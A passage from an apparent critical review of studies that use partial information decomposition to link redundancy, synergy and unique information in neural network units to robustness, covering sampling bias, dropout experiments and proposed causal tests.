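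AlexNet's last pooling layer also keeps a grid, of six by six positions, while the other three networks average each channel as ResNet-50 does. VGG-16 and AlexNet, the two networks with low unique rates, are therefore the only two whose units may be single positions. A single position responds only when a pattern occurs in its part of the image, so it usually carries less information about the label than the average of the whole channel. If all the units in a layer carry little information, the differences between them are small, and sampling error in the joint information can lower the unique rate further. Repeating the measurement with the grids in VGG-16 and AlexNet averaged would show whether their low rates come from the networks or from the choice of unit.

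(CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images would shrink to a single position per channel in VGG-16. But the standard AlexNet and Inception V3 can't process images that small, so Liu and colleagues must have enlarged the images or modified at least those two networks.)

They also compared images that a network classified correctly with images that it got wrong. The correct ones had higher unique rates at every severity, and the difference was largest when corruption was mild. This is weak evidence that unique information helps classification, because correctly classified images are the ones whose activations match their labels, so selecting them makes the units look more informative about the label. An accurate network also makes few mistakes under mild corruption, so the misclassified group is small and sampling error inflates its joint information the most. This lowers the unique rate in that group and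 could explain why the difference was largest under mild corruption.

### Sampling bias with 100 classes

Liu and colleagues don't report how many images they used. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so 100 classes would supply 5,000 images. With that many images and ten bins per unit, chance adds about 0.09 nats to the estimated information for a single unit and 0.98 nats for a pair.

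This can change the ranking of networks. Suppose the units in one network carry 0.2 nats each and 0.36 nats per pair, while those in another carry 0.8 and 1.44. The true redundancy rate is 56% in both. If the bias is about the same for informative and uninformative units, the estimated rates are 22% and 37%. The second network looks much more redundant only because its units are more informative, so the same bias matters less. In this example, the number of classes affects how the networks compare, although Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't.

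CIFAR-10 is much less vulnerable to this bias. With ten classes and 10,000 test images, the same two networks would have estimated rates of 50% and 54%. The perfect ranking also appeared on CIFAR-10, so bias is unlikely to fully explain it. Bias better explains the high synergy rates on ImageNet, where two independent units that carry no information about the label have an expected synergy rate of about 91%. Liu and colleagues describe no correction for the bias, such as shuffling the labels.

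### Damaged units and damaged images

The idea that redundant units can compensate for one another comes partly from a study of small networks. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units on two simple tasks, copying the first of two input bits and computing their exclusive-or. They applied dropout during training, switching off randomly chosen units on each pass with probabilities of up to 0.5.

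Dropout raised the redundancy rate in both tasks. Proca and colleagues then removed units permanently, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Networks trained with dropout withstood these removals better, and on the copying task they kept working until more than half of their units were gone. On exclusive-or, removing the most synergistic units seriously impaired performance even after dropout.

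The dropout comparison is better evidence of cause than a comparison of six different designs, because dropout was a deliberate change to otherwise similar networks. It shows that dropout increases both redundancy and resistance to removal, but not that redundancy causes the resistance. Proca and colleagues described redundancy as required for robustness to perturbations in the abstract of a 2022 preprint, but the abstract of the published version omits this claim.

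Their measurements also differ from those of Liu and colleagues. Here, information was measured about the next layer's activity, so redundancy could include information unrelated to the correct answer. Robustness meant coping with the loss of units, which is a different problem from recognising a degraded image.

Duplicate units protect a network against independent faults in its units, but classifying a degraded image correctly requires different kinds of evidence for the same label. Suppose two units both detect cats by their fur. If a fault disables one, the other still works, but if blur removes the texture of the fur from a photograph, both fail. If one unit detected fur and the other detected pointed ears, blur might affect only the first.

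Measurements on clean images may not distinguish these two pairs. If every cat has visible fur and ears and no dog triggers either detector, all four units are on for cats and off for dogs, so any definition of redundancy gives both pairs the same value. The pairs behave differently only when something hides the fur. This is a limitation of the proposal to predict robustness from clean images alone.

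### Synergy and learning several tasks

To explain why synergistic networks were less stable, Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Proca and colleagues, in which removing the most synergistic units did more harm than removing the least synergistic, especially in exclusive-or networks. But under the minimum rule, a unit has high average synergy if it adds information to that of its partners for any reason, and a dead unit has none, so removing a high-synergy unit should do more harm than removing a dead one. Proca and colleagues leave open whether synergistic units matter because they carry more information, because the task requires combining inputs, or because synergy is fragile. Comparing units with equal individual information would help separate these possibilities.

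Their other experiments examined what makes synergy increase. In a simulated 3D arena, agents had to choose a direction by computing the exclusive-or of two barriers' types. Synergy rose when the agents moved on to a version with three barriers, although they never learned it perfectly. It did not rise when they moved on to longer platforms with the same two barriers. Extra training on new tasks wasn't enough, so the increase seems to depend on having another input to combine.

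In a third set of experiments, recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, learned pairs of decision tasks. Each task required comparing two stimuli in one of two sets of inputs. When the tasks used different sets, networks trained on the two tasks alternately ended with higher accuracy and more synergy than networks trained on one task after the other, which partly forgot the first task. The order of training made little difference when both tasks used the same set.

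Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy helps a network to combine different sources of information. They would expect a network that assigns separate units to separate tasks to show unique information instead. The minimum rule can't reliably distinguish these cases. If one unit handles the first task and another handles the second, and both are equally informative, the rule counts half of their joint information as redundant and half as synergistic, as in the second pair in the earlier table. Learning two tasks could therefore raise measured synergy because the network divides the tasks between units. Proca and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their logic and arena experiments with I-min, but I-min has the same limitation.

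### Redundant first, unique later

Redundancy also changes while a single network learns. *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models* (Tax, Mediano and Shanahan, 2017) followed 100 restricted Boltzmann machines as they learned to recognise handwritten digits. A restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of visible units, for the image and its label, and one layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the visible units. Because the units are binary, their information about the label is finite and can be calculated without grouping their values into bins.

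Tax and colleagues used the actual I-min measure, with the label as target, and corrected their estimates by shuffling. In machines with 20 hidden units, pairs of hidden units first gained mostly redundant information. Unique information then overtook redundant information, while synergy and joint information rose throughout. Dependence between hidden units rose, then fell back to almost zero. They report the same pattern with BROJA and another newer measure, so it doesn't depend on I-min.

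They interpret the second phase as specialisation, but some of the rise in unique information could also come from units losing their information about the label, even if the remaining units didn't specialise further. They found that midway through training, about half the units lost most of this information while the rest kept gaining it. For example, in a layer with ten informative and ten uninformative units, 100 of the 190 pairs contain one of each. All the information in such a pair is unique or synergistic, because the uninformative unit has none to share.

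Increasing the machine's hidden layer from 20 to 500 units cut the error rate from about 20% to 5%, while each unit carried less information about the label. The unique information in a pair of units fell in absolute terms but grew as a share of the pair's total. In larger machines, Tax and colleagues had to examine larger groups of units to find the strongest synergy, so Liu and colleagues' pairwise measurements may miss more of the synergy in a layer of 2,048 units than in a small one.

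Liu and colleagues cite the two phases in support of their link between unique information and accuracy. The phases describe how one kind of small network changes during training, with the transition happening early. They don't establish whether large convolutional networks change in the same way. If they do, and if redundancy causes stability, then a network's accuracy should vary more between corruptions as its redundancy falls. Saved copies from a single training run would be enough to check this.

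### Separating cause from correlation

The redundancy rate can't determine robustness by itself. In ResNet-50, the output layer adds up the averaged channels with different weights. If we replace one informative channel with 2,049 identical copies and give each copy 1/2,049 of its outgoing weights, the network gives the same output for every image, clean or corrupted, apart from rounding. But the layer now has 4,096 units, and about a quarter of all pairs are exact copies with a redundancy rate of 100%. If the other pairs average 30%, the overall average rises to about 48%, although the network is no more robust.

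Training doesn't normally produce thousands of copies, so redundancy that arises naturally might still be useful. Testing this requires changing redundancy during training while keeping the design, data and training recipe fixed. Safaai and colleagues' penalty on channel overlap would be one way to do this, since it didn't reduce accuracy. Training with five penalty strengths, some negative to encourage overlap, and ten random seeds for each would give 50 comparable networks.

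Dropout applied to whole channels should provide a second way to change redundancy, which is useful because either method could also affect robustness in some other way. If, among networks with similar clean accuracy, both methods gave the same relationship between redundancy and accuracy on corrupted images, redundancy would be the more likely cause. If only dropout helped, the benefit would probably come from another effect of dropout.

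Comparisons between networks should include BROJA redundancy about the label, corrected for sampling bias, and a separate measurement of peer overlap. They should also include tests with corrupted images and with random faults in individual channels. Copies of a channel are likely to help with the faults, but only channels that rely on different evidence are likely to help with the corrupted images.

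A quicker first step would be to compare existing networks. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, with the same design and kind of unit, and VGG-16 with and without batch normalization. Liu and colleagues' analysis takes almost two hours per network and data set, so comparing these pairs would take about a day. Two pairs can't establish a cause, but if the more redundant version of the same network were less stable, the perfect ranking of six different designs would be much less convincing.
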